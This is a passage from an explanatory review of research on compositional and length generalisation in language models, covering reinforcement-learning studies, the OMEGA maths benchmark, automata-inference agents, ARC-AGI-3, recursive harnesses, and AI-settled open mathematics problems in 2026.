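GeoQuery pairs questions about geography with database queries. Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but most gains were only one to four points. The COGS scores were still below the 86% that a model could reach without any structural generalisation.

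When Fu and Liu let the Llama model answer each question ten times, most of the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared. On SCAN's longer answers, the supervised version and one reinforcement version each found the right answer at least once for 23.8% of questions, and the other reinforcement version did so for 24.4%. The supervised version could already produce those answers but ranked them too low. Its mistakes also contained more of the sequences frequent in the training data.

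In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, extra attempts increased the advantage of reinforcement learning. On problems with five operations, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The difference may arise because their model wrote out its reasoning and so could discover a better method, whereas the SCAN and COGS examples pair each input directly with its final output.

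### Where the first combinations come from

Several later studies examine whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only extend an existing ability to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, and not at all otherwise, even though it could solve the separate parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on four-step string problems. Scores stayed below 3% when reinforcement learning was used without a supervised warm-up. A warm-up on combinations brought scores to about 40% and 48% on two versions of the task, and reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50% and 61%.

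*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the weights in the formula suggest how both could be right. If a model solves 1% of its practice problems, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a success to learn from, compared with fewer than 0.2% if it solves 0.01%. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, and it could already solve a few three-step problems before training began. A model that starts on chains of three to five parts without having seen a chain may have no successes to learn from.

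Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, conclude that supervised examples teach models to compose programs, while reinforcement learning maintains that ability but doesn't enable deeper composition. A handful of examples that left no room for a shortcut was enough, while ten times as many that allowed shortcuts had no effect. This agrees with Pruthi and colleagues' warning about new sequences that compute old functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports, to the contrary, that reinforcement learning turned weak ingredients from pretraining into reliable multi-step strategies, but only if pretraining had already organised the basic steps into procedures.

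The evidence is more consistent that reinforcement learning can extend combinations of skills that a model has already begun to make. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combinations also improves the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills may not be enough to learn to combine them.

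The difficulty of a combination depends on its shape as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes they had not practised. They mastered balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and trees that kept branching to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), stayed difficult even compared with other trees of the same depth.

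### Three kinds of mathematical generalisation

Sun and colleagues divide new mathematics problems into three kinds, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

| Kind | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
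| Compositional: two methods together | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative: a different method | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

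In the compositional example, the polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. In the transformative example, listing cases works for the practice problem but becomes impractical as n grows. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 240 for n = 5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per setting. Exploratory generalisation improved most, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty levels the model had practised and 53 points at harder ones, but in geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. On compositional problems, the model usually gained about 6 points or less, even where it had improved greatly on both skills separately. On transformative problems, its accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case it fell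 by 30 points, from 70% before training, apparently because training had made the model rely on the usual method.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the compositional result was poor because the training rewarded only separate skills. Their own model also failed to combine operations under those conditions. But the two tests also differ in that a string problem states which operations to apply and in what order, while the polynomial problem requires the solver to see that factoring will help. *OMEGA* is therefore good evidence that practising separate methods doesn't teach a small model when to combine them, but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do with more varied problems or a larger model.

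### Discovering the rules of a hidden system

Written reasoning can also help a model work out unfamiliar rules from its own experiments. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents query a hidden automaton. An agent could ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct.

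Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings with an even number of a's. The agent learns that it accepts the empty string and "aa" but not "a". An automaton that accepts everything except "a" would give the same answers, so the agent needs to ask about a string on which the two differ, such as "aaa". Classic algorithms find such strings systematically by looking for a continuation that is valid after one history and invalid after another, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

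The agents sometimes succeeded, and reasoning models did much better than others, but performance dropped sharply as the number of states grew. The agents chose uninformative queries, failed to combine the answers and proposed automata that didn't follow from the evidence. According to the project's page, *Agentic Automata Learning*, the gap between the number of queries the agents made and the number a classic algorithm needed also grew with larger automata. The agents could infer some hidden structure, but less reliably than an algorithm designed for the task.

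ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability in interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These scores show that a language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. They don't measure how much practice on similar environments contributed. Because the result changed by almost 30 points with the setup, neither score measures the network alone.

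### Programs around the model

A harness is the program that manages a model's inputs, tools and memory. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into familiar calls to the model. An ordinary harness puts the whole history of a task into the model's input, which grows until it is unlike anything in the training data. A Recursive Language Model keeps the long text outside the main model's input. The main model writes code that splits the text into pieces and passes each piece to a fresh call of the model.

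To count the spam in 10,000 messages, for example, the code could split them into batches of 20, use a separate model call to label each batch, and add up the totals. For 80,000 messages, the same code would run more batches. The researchers describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that each is a problem the model can already solve, even if the whole task is new.

Researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight items. With a recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Training also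 carried over between subjects with a similar structure, for example from finding documents in a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

A harness that could run code but not make separate model calls did well on tasks that code alone could solve, such as following links in a graph, but did poorly on tasks that required reading and judging every piece of the input.

Much of the length generalisation here comes from the code, since a loop works for any number of batches. The system resembles the parsers that did well on SLOG in this respect, but the model writes the loop itself and has to recognise when a new task needs it. The combined system can therefore generalise in a way that the network alone can't. A strategy that transfers so easily might also transfer to tasks it doesn't suit. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*,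 looked for this and didn't find it. The one result that seemed to show it changed size with the random seed.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem rules out one kind of contamination, because no text contains its solution. AI systems settled three well-known ones in 2026:

- Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).
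- The Jacobian conjecture says that if a certain determinant built from a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.
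- Every complex matrix with at least two rows maps some line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether bounded linear operators on an infinite-dimensional (separable) Hilbert space always have a comparable subspace. An internal Anthropic model found an operator that has none, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

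These results refute the claim that language models can only retrieve or lightly adapt solutions from their training text. They also refute the general claim that these models fail on problems beyond those they have practised. *OMEGA*'s near-zero scores on transformative problems, for instance, come from a small model after one kind of training, so they don't establish a limit on language models as such.

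They do not refute the more careful claim that models solve new problems by combining familiar steps. A new counterexample can consist entirely of known techniques used in an order nobody had tried, and much of human mathematics works the same way. To find out whether a model had invented a technique, mathematicians would have to compare its argument with earlier ones step by step.

The proofs also don't show that models are reliable. Someone looking for a counterexample can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes the check, whereas someone asking an ordinary question usually gets one answer and may have no way to check it. A system can therefore settle a famous conjecture and still fail on an unfamiliar version of a simple task. The proofs don't reveal what the network computes between written steps, either. They don't change the evidence from small transformers about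 shortcuts, length and internal maps, because that evidence concerns what particular networks learned from particular data.
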